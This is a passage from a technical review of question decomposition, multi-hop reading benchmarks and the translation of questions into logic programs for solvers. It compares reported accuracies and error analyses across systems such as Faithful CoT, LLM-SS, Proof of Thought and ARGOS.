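The weaker models usually did better with either kind of decomposition than with direct answers. With isolated subquestions, Llama-3.3-70B went from 45.5% to 68.3% on Bamboogle and from 24.5% to 31.2% on MuSiQue. The researchers did not test free-form chain-of-thought on these models, so these gains show only that subquestions are better than a one-line answer.

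Decomposition also cannot supply facts that a model lacks. Madhwal and colleagues found that when GPT-5.1's direct and shared answers disagreed, both were wrong 67.1% of the time. Decomposition corrected a wrong direct answer in 15.3% of these cases and made a correct one wrong in 17.6%. Disagreement is still a useful warning, and the researchers propose that a model reply "I don't know" when its two answers conflict.

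### Multi-hop reading: bridge and comparison questions

In multi-hop reading, the model receives several passages and must combine information from at least two of them to answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test this, since their prompts contained no passages.

The full version of HotpotQA gives the model ten Wikipedia paragraphs per question, of which two are relevant, according to *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025). 2WikiMultiHopQA also supplies ten paragraphs, and MuSiQue supplies 20. MuSiQue's questions link simpler ones into chains of two to four steps, which *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) says is meant to stop models from skipping part of the chain. However, *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) notes that many of the questions with three or four steps are unnatural and hard even for people to understand.

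Most questions in these sets are either comparison questions or bridge questions. A comparison question compares two things, as in "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" A model can write both subquestions at the start and answer them in either order (1996 and 2004, so yes). A bridge question follows a chain from one thing to another. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, so the model first has to find its manufacturer, Mack Rides, and then ask which country Mack Rides is from (Germany).

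The second subquestion of a bridge question cannot be complete until the model has answered the first. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) explains that a subquestion that lacks the linking name can fail to retrieve the passages it needs. The paper's system therefore classifies each question first, then writes the subquestions of a bridge question one at a time, using the original question and all earlier answers. *Dep-Search* (2026) compared three ways of decomposing multi-hop questions with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the method that ignored dependencies between subquestions scored lowest.

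Isolation is therefore likely to matter more for bridge questions, where each step receives only a short answer from the previous one, without any qualification or doubt that was attached to it. The two lookups in a comparison question do not need each other's context.

### How errors compound

If a question needs n steps, and step i is right with probability pᵢ, then the chance that every step is right is

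P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

as long as the errors are independent. Three steps at 95% each give 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, and four give about 0.81. To get three steps right 95% of the time, a model would need about 98.3% on each.

Errors also compound across steps in free-form chain-of-thought, so compounding does not by itself produce an accuracy gap. The difference is that a free-form model sees the whole question, so it may notice that an intermediate answer doesn't fit and go back. *GRASP* (2026), which answers subquestions in order with separate agents, has no such mechanism. An agent can repeat its own search, but once it settles on a wrong answer, every later agent builds on that answer and the chain can no longer be correct.

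In an example from Madhwal and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. Working through subquestions, the model named Keith Parkinson as the artist and gave his date of birth as 22 October 1958. The artist was actually Larry Elmore, born on 5 August 1948. When asked directly, the model gave the right date. It had answered the subquestions in a shared context, which shows that having the earlier steps in context doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from a mistake in them.

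A pipeline can limit accuracy losses by leaving a subquestion unresolved instead of guessing. In *Hi-Q* (2026), the system marks a subquestion as unresolved when the documents cannot answer it, then refines it. The researchers also tested whether generating several first splits and voting among them would raise accuracy. The gains were small, and they take this as a sign that bad early splits rarely affect the final answer.

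Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report error rates for individual steps in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They gave Qwen3.5 models the passages and reference subquestions for MuSiQue. The models answered the subquestions in order, with each answer inserted into the next subquestion. In the last step, the model answered the original question using its own earlier answers. On four-step questions, the 9-billion-parameter model's error rates were 13.2%, 24.9%, 28.2% and 39.2% for the successive steps.

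If these errors were independent, all four steps would be right about 28% of the time. The actual figure was close, at about 34%. But the final answer was right in 70.5% of cases, so more than half of the correct answers had at least one step that did not match the reference. This is partly because the researchers accepted alternative wordings for final answers but not for individual steps. Even so, multiplying the step accuracies can greatly overstate how often a chain ends in a wrong answer.

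On two-step questions, the same model got the first step wrong 8.9% of the time and the last step wrong 39.3% of the time. In 88% of its wrong answers, the model got only the last step wrong.

Splitting the question seems to be a smaller problem, at least for these test sets. *PRISM* (2025), which describes a retrieval system built from several language-model agents, attributes only 8% of 100 inspected failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue to the decomposition. In those cases, the system had typically split the question too finely.

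Leaving out a subquestion may do more harm than adding one. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared the number of subquestions its system generated for 2WikiMultiHopQA with the number each question needed. It scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.408 when the system wrote one subquestion too few, 0.479 when it wrote the right number and 0.686 when it wrote one too many. A redundant step seems unlikely to help that much. The three groups contain different questions, and the system may have added a step more often on the easier ones.

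### Where decomposition helps with passages

A model can answer two questions correctly and still fail to combine the answers. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap when they introduced self-ask, a prompt that has the model write and answer follow-up questions before it answers the main one. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong, and finds it in newer models too. Subquestions can close this gap by making the model write down the intermediate answer. Free-form chain-of-thought does the same, so comparing either method with direct answers cannot show which of the two is better.

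Khot and colleagues compared their system, decomposed prompting, with chain-of-thought. One prompt shows a model how to write the next subquestion and name the component that should answer it. That component may be another prompt with its own worked examples, a search engine or an ordinary program. The answer goes back into the first prompt, and the model then writes the next subquestion.

Decomposed prompting was more accurate than chain-of-thought at answering questions about long passages of invented facts, such as which actors appeared in a made-up film and which awards it won. This was true in every setting tested, including questions that combined these relations in new ways. Accuracy rose slightly further when different types of subquestion had their own prompts.

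Because the facts were invented, the model could not recall answers from training, so the task tests reading rather than recall. But the result depends partly on GPT-3's input limit of 2,049 tokens (short pieces of text). The researchers had to shorten the passages to fit four worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt, while the separate prompts for subquestions held eight short examples each. Models now accept far longer inputs, so separate prompts have mostly lost this advantage.

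Khot and colleagues also tested retrieval from large collections of Wikipedia paragraphs, using 300 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The baseline searched once with the original question, while the decomposed version searched separately for each subquestion. Decomposition improved answers on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA, the gains were mostly with smaller models, and the two versions were about equal with Codex, the largest model tested.

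This system is looser than factored decomposition because its final prompt receives the original question and all the retrieved paragraphs, and the model answers from those. The subquestions help it find the right text but don't determine the answer. For example, a search for "Lost Gravity" may miss a page about Mack Rides that a search for "Mack Rides" would find. This retrieval benefit doesn't require isolating anything when the model answers.

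Later papers on retrieval systems report similar advantages. *D²F-ReAG* (2026), which chooses its subquestions as it goes and filters what it retrieves, beat every other system in its comparison on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, it led the best rival by only 0.9 points (63.4% against 62.5%). That rival also decomposes questions, but the paper criticizes its fixed decomposition and the irrelevant text that builds up across its searches.

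Results depend heavily on how a question is decomposed. *Hi-Q* lists results for four methods on 2,417 MuSiQue questions, all with GPT-3.5-Turbo and the same search system. Self-ask scored 15.6 on answer recall, and least-to-most prompting, which works from the easiest subquestion to the hardest, scored 13.4. Two newer decomposition methods scored 26.8 and 29.3. The table has no free-form baseline, so it shows only that early decomposition prompts were far from the best possible.

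*Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (2022) reports a gain on a different reading test, DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic over a passage. The system alternates between asking one simple question and answering it, and it can use specialised components for steps that a language model does badly. With few training examples, it scored about five F1 points higher than the best earlier model with the same supervision. As with decomposed prompting, some of the improvement may come from the specialised components.

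### When one pass catches up

Shin and colleagues also show how the benefit changes with the length of the chain. After training each model on single-step questions only, they compared its answers to the whole MuSiQue question in one pass with answers built from the reference subquestions. The model had access to the passages in both cases. The last column below shows the same model's one-pass accuracy after further training on answers it had assembled from subquestions.

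| Steps needed | One pass | Reference subquestions | One pass after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% |

For the 9-billion-parameter model, the subquestions raised accuracy by 20.3 points on two-step questions but only 5.6 on four-step ones, as expected if errors compound across steps. The 2-billion-parameter model gained more at every length, with increases of 28.1 points on two-step questions and 15.4 on four-step ones.

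The comparison favours the subquestion pipeline in two ways. The pipeline received a correct decomposition, which a real system would have to produce, and the one-pass model had been given only single-step examples and wrote no reasoning. After training, the larger model working without subquestions beat the pipeline by 7.6 points on the longest chains, which had four steps, but the pipeline stayed ahead on shorter ones.

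*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) provides related evidence from models trained to reason at length. It tested Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. Accuracy on the separate subquestions was about the same in both modes, but accuracy on the full questions was significantly higher with thinking on. The models had the same facts available either way, and the free-form reasoning helped them combine those facts.

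## Translating StrategyQA questions into programs

In factored decomposition, a language model still combines the subanswers, and it can do so badly. Formal translation gives that last step to a solver. Lyu and colleagues call their version Faithful CoT. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, Faithful CoT was more accurate than free-form chain-of-thought on all ten test sets except StrategyQA.

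### From a question to a Datalog program

One of the six worked examples in the StrategyQA prompt asks whether a pear would sink in water, a question that Wei and colleagues had used for free-form chain-of-thought. In Faithful CoT, the reasoning has to end in a program:

1. The model writes two subquestions, about the density of a pear and the density of water.
2. It answers both from memory in ordinary language: about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre for a pear and 1 for water.
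3. It restates the answers as Datalog facts, `Has_density("pear", 0.6)` and `Has_density("water", 1)`.
4. It writes the condition for a "yes", first in words (only if the pear is denser than water) and then as a rule that compares the two numbers.
5. The Datalog interpreter looks up the densities, finds that 0.6 is not greater than 1, and returns "no".

Because the interpreter computes the answer from the program, the answer must follow from the program's steps, whereas in the free-form chain about toy sets it did not follow from the reasoning. But the model can still make a mistake at each of its four steps. It can generate an irrelevant subquestion, give the wrong density, restate a fact incorrectly or reverse the comparison in the rule. For example, suppose it restated the pear's density as 600, in kilograms per cubic metre, and water's as 1, in grams per cubic centimetre. Both numbers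 are correct in their own units, but the interpreter would evaluate "600 is greater than 1" as true and return "yes". This is a semantic error, which means that the program runs, unlike one with a syntax error, but misstates the meaning of the facts.

Some semantic errors are hard to notice because Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false. If the fact were about "pears" and the rule used "pear", the rule would not match and the program would answer "no", which happens to be right.

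### The same system on dates and on StrategyQA

The table compares Codex's accuracy on 2,290 StrategyQA questions and on Date Understanding, a set of 359 questions such as what tomorrow's date is if yesterday was 30 April 2021. In the first four rows, Codex wrote one response per question, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). In the last three, it wrote 40 responses per question with some randomness, and the final answer was the most common one (self-consistency).

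| Method | StrategyQA | Date Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.9% | 51.3% |
| Free-form chain-of-thought | 72.5% | 59.9% |
| Least-to-most prompting | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Faithful CoT | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 40 | 79.8% | 63.8% |
| Least-to-most, majority of 40 | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Faithful CoT, majority of 40 | 65.2% | 85.5% |

With greedy decoding, Faithful CoT scores 9.5 points lower than standard chain-of-thought prompting on StrategyQA but 21.7 points higher on dates. The standard error of the StrategyQA difference is about 1.4 points, so chance does not explain it. Faithful CoT also scored slightly below direct answers on StrategyQA, so it lost the whole benefit of reasoning before answering.

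Date questions suit a solver because the question supplies the starting date and Python's date functions do the arithmetic without errors. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had Codex work out the result of its own program, accuracy on date questions fell from 81.6% to 57.9%. They did not run this test on StrategyQA.

Least-to-most prompting helps separate the effect of subquestions from the effect of code, because it splits the question in ordinary language without using a program. On StrategyQA, it scored only 0.3 points below chain-of-thought, and Faithful CoT scored a further 9.2 points lower. This fits the results for factored decomposition, where writing subquestions barely reduced accuracy. On date questions, least-to-most prompting accounts for 16.7 points of the 21.7-point gain, and the program adds the other five. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the split is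 approximate.

The pipeline can still do well on questions that require everyday knowledge. Sports Understanding asks whether statements such as "Sam Darnold passed the puck" are plausible. Answering this one requires knowing that Darnold plays American football and that pucks are used in hockey. Faithful CoT scored 99.1% on these questions and chain-of-thought scored 98.6%. But the same plan works for every question, which is to identify the athlete's sport and the action's sport and then compare them. Each StrategyQA question requires a new plan and new relations to express it.

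Self-consistency widened chain-of-thought's lead over Faithful CoT on StrategyQA to 14.6 points, raising chain-of-thought's accuracy by 7.3 points and Faithful CoT's by only 2.2. A majority vote corrects errors that vary between attempts, such as occasional syntax errors. Faithful CoT's small gain suggests that many of the pipeline's errors recurred across attempts.

### Correct answers with flawed steps

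On a yes/no test, a faulty program will often return the right answer by luck. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark any mistakes in the ordinary language or code of chains that had led to correct answers. At least three people judged each chain, and the majority decided. The recruitment platform could not filter for knowledge of Datalog, so the researchers chose people with experience in Scala, another programming language.

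The judges found 66.7% of the StrategyQA chains fully correct. They found errors in the ordinary language in 30.3% and errors in the Datalog in 3.0%. They accepted 87.9% of the date chains and all the sports chains. In one flawed StrategyQA chain, the model correctly answered "yes" to whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its steps included the question of which countries are in Pakistan and the answer that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

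If two-thirds of the correct answers had sound chains, Faithful CoT produced both a correct answer and a sound chain on only about 42% of StrategyQA questions (0.63 × 0.667). This estimate is rough because the percentages correspond to a sample of 33 chains, and agreement between the judges was the lowest of any test set, at 0.455. When the researchers checked the judgments, they found that the judges had wrongly rejected correct StrategyQA chains 8.3% of the time.

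### Why the translations failed

Lyu and colleagues offer two explanations for the StrategyQA result. They think the main cause is that Codex's training data contained little Datalog. As a result, Codex made syntax errors, and including Datalog in the prompt also seemed to worsen its natural-language reasoning. They add that many StrategyQA questions are hard because of the knowledge they require, not the reasoning, so the solver can do little to help.

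To investigate, they examined 70 questions that chain-of-thought had answered correctly and Faithful CoT had answered wrongly.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Datalog | 29% | The program declares the same relation twice |
| Endless subquestions | 24% | A question about whether potatoes are native to Europe leads from the Andes to the "Multiverse" and beyond |
| Irrelevant subquestion | 17% | For a question about margarine on a vegan's toast, the model asks how vegans differ from vegetarians |
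| Wrong knowledge | 10% | The model states that Albuquerque is also known as Yootó, which is a name for Santa Fe |
| Wrong reasoning | 10% | The rule makes a solo pianist need a conductor if the pianist is not one |
| Reversed answer | 6% | The rule gives the condition for "no" where the program expects the condition for "yes" |
| Fact misstated in Datalog | 3% | The model says that two television series are different, then declares them the same |
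| Unknown | 1% | The solver returned "no" where the researchers expected "yes" |

Invalid Datalog is the largest category but accounts for fewer than a third of the cases. Another 19% are broadly semantic errors, in which the model had suitable facts but wrote a rule or statement that did not express the right meaning. In the 27% of cases with irrelevant subquestions or wrong knowledge, the reasoning failed before the model wrote any code.

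Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, cites the same analysis as showing that syntax errors and infinite loops account for 52.9% of all Codex's errors on StrategyQA. This higher figure is the sum of the first two rows, 37 of 70 cases, but Chen misdescribes it in two ways. The 70 cases exclude questions that both methods got wrong, so they are not a sample of all errors. The excluded questions probably include many where the model lacked a fact, so the share for all errors may well be lower. Chen also treats the loops as a kind of syntax error, but in the published example the loop is in the ordinary-language subquestions. Lyu and colleagues saw such loops even when the prompt contained no Datalog, although much less often.

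The point about knowledge explains why a solver might not help, but not why accuracy fell. If the solver added nothing, Faithful CoT should have scored about the same as chain-of-thought, not 9.5 points lower. The shortage of Datalog in training data is a better explanation for the drop, and it implies that a model that is better at programming should score higher.

The project's page on DebugML lists StrategyQA scores of 63.0% for Codex, 51.5% for ChatGPT and 54.0% for GPT-4, so GPT-4 did worse than Codex and only slightly better than random guessing. The same GPT-4 pipeline scored 95.8% on Date Understanding. The 65.2% on StrategyQA that an appendix to the paper appears to credit to GPT-4 is the Codex score with self-consistency. DebugML describes the StrategyQA gap as even larger with GPT-4, but gives no chain-of-thought score for that model and no breakdown of its errors. The low score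 could therefore come from programs that did not run, programs that misstated the question, or both. Most of GPT-4's best results were on tasks that used Python, so they do not show that it could write Datalog well.

### Forcing valid syntax

Chen tested a system, LLM-SS, in which the model can hardly make syntax errors. A model first writes premises in ordinary language, using only plain statements ("A spider has 8 legs") and if-then sentences. A model then translates the premises into the language of Clingo, a logic solver, which derives the answer.

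A language model produces text by scoring every possible next token and picking one. During translation, a filter enforces Clingo's grammar by blocking any token that the grammar forbids at that point. For instance, if the grammar allowed only "True" or "False" after an equals sign, the model would have to choose one of the two.

On StrategyQA, the filter cut the share of unanswered questions from 17.8% to 1.5% and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.5%. Free-form chain-of-thought with Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 60.6%, so the accuracy gap narrowed from 12.1 points to 6.1.

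By the coverage formula, accuracy on the answered questions is lower with the filter than without it. If unanswered questions counted as wrong, this accuracy is a = A/c, which gives 48.5/0.822 ≈ 59.0% without the filter and 54.5/0.985 ≈ 55.3% with it. The last column below instead gives half credit for each unanswered question.

| System | Coverage | Accuracy | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy with random guesses for blanks |
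|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form chain-of-thought | 99.4% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| LLM-SS without the filter | 82.2% | 48.5% | 59.0% | 57.4% |
| LLM-SS with the filter | 98.5% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

When unanswered questions are filled in with random guesses, the filter lowers accuracy by about two points, because it raised coverage by 16.3 points but correct answers by only six. If everything else had stayed the same, the system would have got about 37% of the newly answered questions right, which is worse than guessing, even though the programs for those questions were syntactically valid.

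The filtered system may also have used a different translator. Chen lists Llama2-7B for the unfiltered system, whereas the filtered one used Llama2-7B to write the premises and CodeQwen1.5-7B, a model specialised in code, to translate them. If the translator did change, a specialist translator and a grammar filter together still failed to match chain-of-thought from the small general model. Chen does not report the number of questions, so the sampling error is unknown. The filtered system's half-point lead over GPT-4's 54.0% means little because both scores are so close to chance, though Chen takes it as a sign that a small constrained model can beat a large unconstrained one.

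### What semantic errors look like

Chen blames the remaining gap on two kinds of semantic errors in translation. In some programs, the premises expressed the same sort of information in incompatible ways. One premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", leaving the solver no sensible way to determine which is earlier. A person, or a model reasoning in ordinary language, would immediately recognize that 1519 is in the 16th century. Other programs contained words and phrases that were not in the premises.

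Even Chen's illustration of correct Clingo code contains a subtle mismatch. It translates "If Sam owns a cow, Sam is a farmer" into a rule that applies when the number of cows Sam owns is 1, but "owns a cow" usually means owning at least one. Another rule makes Sam rich if he owns more than five cows, so if he owns six, he is rich but not a farmer. No grammar filter could catch this, because the code is valid, so the translator has to get the meaning right.

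Negation creates a similar problem. In Clingo, "not" succeeds whenever a statement cannot be derived, so a program that uses it treats an omitted fact as false. Clingo uses a separate symbol, a minus sign, to mark a statement as false. Chen prefers Clingo to Prolog, an older logic language, partly in the mistaken belief that Clingo's "not" means a statement is false, while Prolog's means only that it cannot be proved.

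Chen attributes the accuracy loss to translation by elimination, reasoning that the premise-writing stage gathers facts exactly as chain-of-thought does and that the solver makes no mistakes. The first claim is too strong, because in LLM-SS the model writes premises in only two sentence forms and never draws the conclusion itself. With free-form chain-of-thought, the model can fill in a missing premise as it writes its answer, which Clingo cannot do. Some of the loss may therefore come from premises that were accurate but incomplete.

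### Letting the model simulate the solver

*FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) keeps the program but does not use a solver to run it. The model writes a plan, then a Prolog program, then a simulation of a Prolog interpreter's search, and finally an answer. The code does not have to run, and the model can use its own knowledge to get past a gap or a mismatched name.

| Model | Faithful CoT | FLARE |
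|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 70.2% |
| Command R | 59.7% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 57.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.5% | 65.5% |

FLARE was 7.3 to 17 points more accurate than Faithful CoT on StrategyQA, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of removing the solver. With Faithful CoT, the first three models scored zero on dates, sports and four sets of maths problems, which suggests they rarely produced usable programs. Their StrategyQA scores may mostly reflect the system's default answer. The GPT-3.5 results for Faithful CoT match DebugML's ChatGPT figures on every test set the two share, so they are not independent confirmation.

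FLARE also loses the guarantee that motivated the pipeline, because when a model imitates the search, its answer no longer has to follow from the code. When the program is valid, Arakelyan and colleagues can compare the imitation with a real Prolog run, but this measures faithfulness afterward without enforcing it.

### A bias towards "yes"

Later systems replaced Datalog with Z3, a satisfiability checker from Microsoft that looks for values that make all the statements in a program true together. *Proof of Thought* (Ganguly, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) had a model write programs in a custom format based on JSON, a common way of structuring data, and used software to convert them into logic for Z3. If a program failed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

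One question was whether Javier Sotomayor, the high jumper, could jump over the head of an average giraffe. The program recorded his best jump as 2.45 metres and the giraffe's height as 5.5 metres, then used Z3 to check whether the jump could be at least as high as the giraffe. No values satisfied all three statements, so the answer was "no".

The system translated 82.4% of 1,000 StrategyQA questions into programs that ran. It answered "yes" to 91.4% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", but also to 54.0% of those whose correct answer was "no". If these rates cover only the programs that ran, accuracy on those questions was about 67%, or about 55% overall if the remaining questions are counted as wrong.

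The bias probably comes partly from how the project's software, ProofOfThought, interprets Z3's output. It converts "satisfiable" into "yes" and "unsatisfiable" into "no". If the giraffe program had left out the animal's height, Z3 could have chosen any height, such as two metres, and the answer would have become "yes". Incomplete Z3 programs therefore tend to produce a "yes", whereas incomplete Datalog programs tend to produce a "no". In both cases, the direction of the error comes from the solver's conventions rather than the subject of the question.

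### Results with stronger models

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh et al., 2025) compared text answers with solver answers for five newer models on 500 StrategyQA questions. The models wrote their programs in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers like Z3. The correct answer was "yes" for 219 questions, so always answering "no" would have scored 56.2%.

| Model | Text | Solver | Difference (points) | "Yes" answers from the solver |
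|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3% | 79.8% | −1.5 | 160 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85.8% | 77.6% | +8.2 | 245 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.9% | 67.2% | +15.7 | 343 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9% | 53.6% | +18.3 | 419 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 67.6% | 45.0% | +22.6 | 482 |

For every model, the solver's right and wrong answers add up to all 500 questions, so the loss came entirely from programs that ran but gave wrong answers. With Flash Lite, the solver answered "yes" to 482 questions, more than twice the number for which "yes" was correct. But the same model could write useful SMT-LIB, since it gained 34.8 points from the solver on ProofWriter, where the text supplies the facts and rules.

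The two models that reason at length before responding, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, lost the least accuracy with the solver. For them, the text condition is close to free-form chain-of-thought. R1 scored 8.2 points lower with the solver, a gap of more than three standard errors, while o3-mini scored 1.5 points higher, a difference well within chance. But o3-mini's text score was lower than either DeepSeek model's, so its gap was small partly because it had less accuracy to lose. With the solver, o3-mini and R1 differed by only 2.2 points. The other three models may have written less reasoning in the text condition, so their gaps could be larger against a full chain-of-thought baseline.

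A solver reports syntax errors immediately but does not flag semantic ones. To find signs of semantic errors, Ganguly and colleagues generated several programs for each question and measured how much their structure varied. They scored each measure by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For o3-mini, one measure of structural variety scored 0.93 on ProofWriter but only 0.74 on StrategyQA.

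Combining many measures raised the StrategyQA figure to 0.79. In a sample of 100 questions, withholding the ten most doubtful answers reduced the error rate from 22% to 15.6%, because eight of the ten were wrong. The same approach worked less well for DeepSeek V3, where withholding 5% of answers reduced the error rate only from about 37% to 34%. A model that misunderstands a question the same way every time will produce consistent programs, which makes its answers look more reliable than they are.

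The strongest result comes from GPT-5, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken. *Benchmarks* (2025), a results page for the ProofOfThought software, reports an October 2025 test on 100 StrategyQA questions. With SMT-LIB, every program ran and accuracy was 84%. With the custom JSON format, 86% of programs ran and accuracy was 68%, or about 79% on the questions answered. Most of the 16-point difference between the formats therefore came from programs that failed to run. This supports part of Lyu and colleagues' explanation, namely that a formal language a model has rarely seen can lower accuracy even when the model is strong.

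The bias towards "yes" also disappeared. The precision and recall figures for SMT-LIB imply that 39 answers were "yes", when "yes" was correct for 41 questions, and that seven "yes" answers and nine "no" answers were wrong. All 16 errors came from programs that ran.

*Benchmarks* includes no free-form score for GPT-5, so it does not show whether a gap remains. The closest reference point is the 90.2% that Google's PaLM 2 scored in 2023 with chain-of-thought and self-consistency, which Ganguly and colleagues cite in *Proof of Thought*. PaLM 2 answered a different set of questions, and the standard error on GPT-5's 84% is almost four points. GPT-5's questions came from StrategyQA's public training set, so the model may have seen some of the answers before.

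## Premises that a question leaves unstated

The StrategyQA programs contained facts that the model had recalled from training, such as the height of a giraffe. When a question comes with a passage, a translator can instead turn the passage into formulas sentence by sentence, and the solver has only what the passage states. Writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know, so even an accurate translation often lacks a fact that the answer needs.

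### Why a solver returns "unknown"

A deductive solver takes premises, which are formulas extracted from the text, and a query, which is the statement to judge true or false. It checks whether the premises imply the query or its negation. If they imply neither, both answers are compatible with the text, and a solver such as Prover9, which Pan and colleagues used for FOLIO, returns "unknown". Datalog would return "no" here.

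A missing fact can be so obvious that it is easy to overlook. *Logic-of-Thought* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example problem containing the rule that a person who reads a book becomes smarter. LINC, a system that translates problems into formulas for Prover9, left out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, so the prover could not apply the rule to Harry. Liu and colleagues classify this as information lost in translation. It could equally count as an unstated premise, since hardly any writer would state that Harry is a person, depending on how much a translator should add.

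A solver's output may not show whether a premise was missing from the question or lost in translation. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a maths problem in which three numbers add up to 500, the first is 200 and the second is twice the third. Codex wrote a formula for the total but did not set it to 500, and the solver reported that several answers were possible. It would have reported the same thing if the question had not given the total. *SymDiag* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faulty reasoning, therefore separates translation errors from reasoning failures and lists missing premises among the evidence the system can report.

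Language models are fairly good at noticing when premises are missing. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), the best model tested recognised incomplete sets of premises with an F1 score of about 0.93, whether one or four premises were missing. But it got worse at picking out the relevant premises among those that remained as the number missing increased.

### The arctic fox

Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, take an example from a children's reading exercise. The passage explains that some animals change colour in winter and that the arctic fox, which is brown in summer, turns white. The task is to judge the statement that the coat turns white "because white absorbs the sun and is warmer". The statement is false because white surfaces reflect sunlight, a fact the passage never mentions.

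The relevant formulas from the passage are:

- `brown(fox, summer)`
- `turns_white(fox, winter)`

The query becomes:

- `absorbs(white, sun) ∧ warmer(coat) ∧ turns_white(fox, winter)`

The symbol ∧ means "and". The last part of the query is in the passage, but nothing there confirms or rules out the other two, so the solver returns "unknown". Cotnareanu and colleagues then add three rules, where → means "implies":

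1. `turns_white(fox, winter) → reflects(fox, sun)`
2. `reflects(fox, sun) → ¬absorbs(fox, sun)`
3. `¬absorbs(fox, sun) ∧ turns_white(fox, winter) → ¬absorbs(white, sun)`

Now the solver can derive that the fox reflects the sun, that it does not absorb the sun, and finally that white does not absorb the sun. This contradicts part of the query, so the answer is "false".

A person needs only one extra fact here, but the solver needs three rules because it treats the fox and the colour white as unrelated symbols. The last rule is also logically doubtful because it draws a conclusion about a colour from a single fox.

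The formulas also leave out the word "because", and no extra premise can fix this. If white did absorb sunlight and the coat were warmer, the solver would return "true" even if foxes turned white purely for camouflage.

### Abduction

Cotnareanu and colleagues call the search for missing premises abduction, a word that more often means inference to the best explanation. In their definition, P implies neither Q nor ¬Q, and the task is to find a set of commonsense premises C such that

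(P ∧ C) ⊢ Q or (P ∧ C) ⊢ ¬Q

where ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. Without the requirement that C be common sense, the task would be trivial, because one could simply add Q itself.

They also assume that common sense as a whole is consistent with P, and prove that the answer then does not depend on which commonsense premises one finds. If one set of premises, C₁, implied Q together with P, and another set, C₂, implied ¬Q together with P, then P, C₁ and C₂ would contradict each other. This cannot happen because C₁ and C₂ are both part of common sense, which is assumed to be consistent with P.

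The proof requires everyone to hold the same commonsense beliefs. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026) later dropped that assumption in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* because reasonable people can hold incompatible premises.

### How ARGOS finds missing premises

The method of Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, ARGOS, alternates between a solver and a language model:

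1. The solver checks whether P, plus any premises added so far, settles the query. If not, it returns the backbone, which is the set of simple statements and negations that it can already derive.
2. The model answers the question five times with chain-of-thought. If its confidence in the most common answer is above a threshold, ARGOS returns that answer.
3. Otherwise, the program picks one or two statements from the backbone and asks the model to complete a rule of the form "L₁ and L₂ imply ___".
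4. The model scores the rule for plausibility and for relevance to the problem. If both scores are above 0.3, the rule joins the premises and the process starts again. If not, the program tries another rule.
5. If the model finds no acceptable rule, or the threshold runs out, ARGOS returns the most common answer from the vote.

The confidence in step 2 is

c* = (1/5) Σ cᵢ

where the sum covers only the chains that gave the most common answer and cᵢ is the model's confidence in chain i. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each round, so ARGOS accepts less certain votes as the search goes on.

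Starting from the backbone ensures that every new rule has an effect. The rule's conditions are already established, so the solver can derive the conclusion immediately and add it to the backbone. In the fox example, `turns_white(fox, winter)` leads to `reflects(fox, sun)`, which can then be the condition of the next rule. The program prioritizes statements that share people or things with many others in the backbone, because a problem that gives six facts about John and one about Jane, for example, is probably about John.

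The plausibility filter in ARGOS is lenient. For most test sets, ARGOS prompts the model to say whether a rule seems contradictory and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A rule passes if "no" gets more than 0.3, so it can pass even when the model gives "yes" a higher probability. In a human review of 50 rules for FOLIO, the plausibility filter was correct 76% of the time and the relevance filter 91%.

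### Results when translation is held fixed

Cotnareanu and colleagues compared ARGOS with several other methods on true/false questions. They used a test set's official translations into formulas when these existed and otherwise had Claude Opus 4 write the formulas, then removed questions whose translation had failed. This largely separates the effect of missing premises from that of programs that will not run, although subtler translation errors, like the lost "because", can remain.

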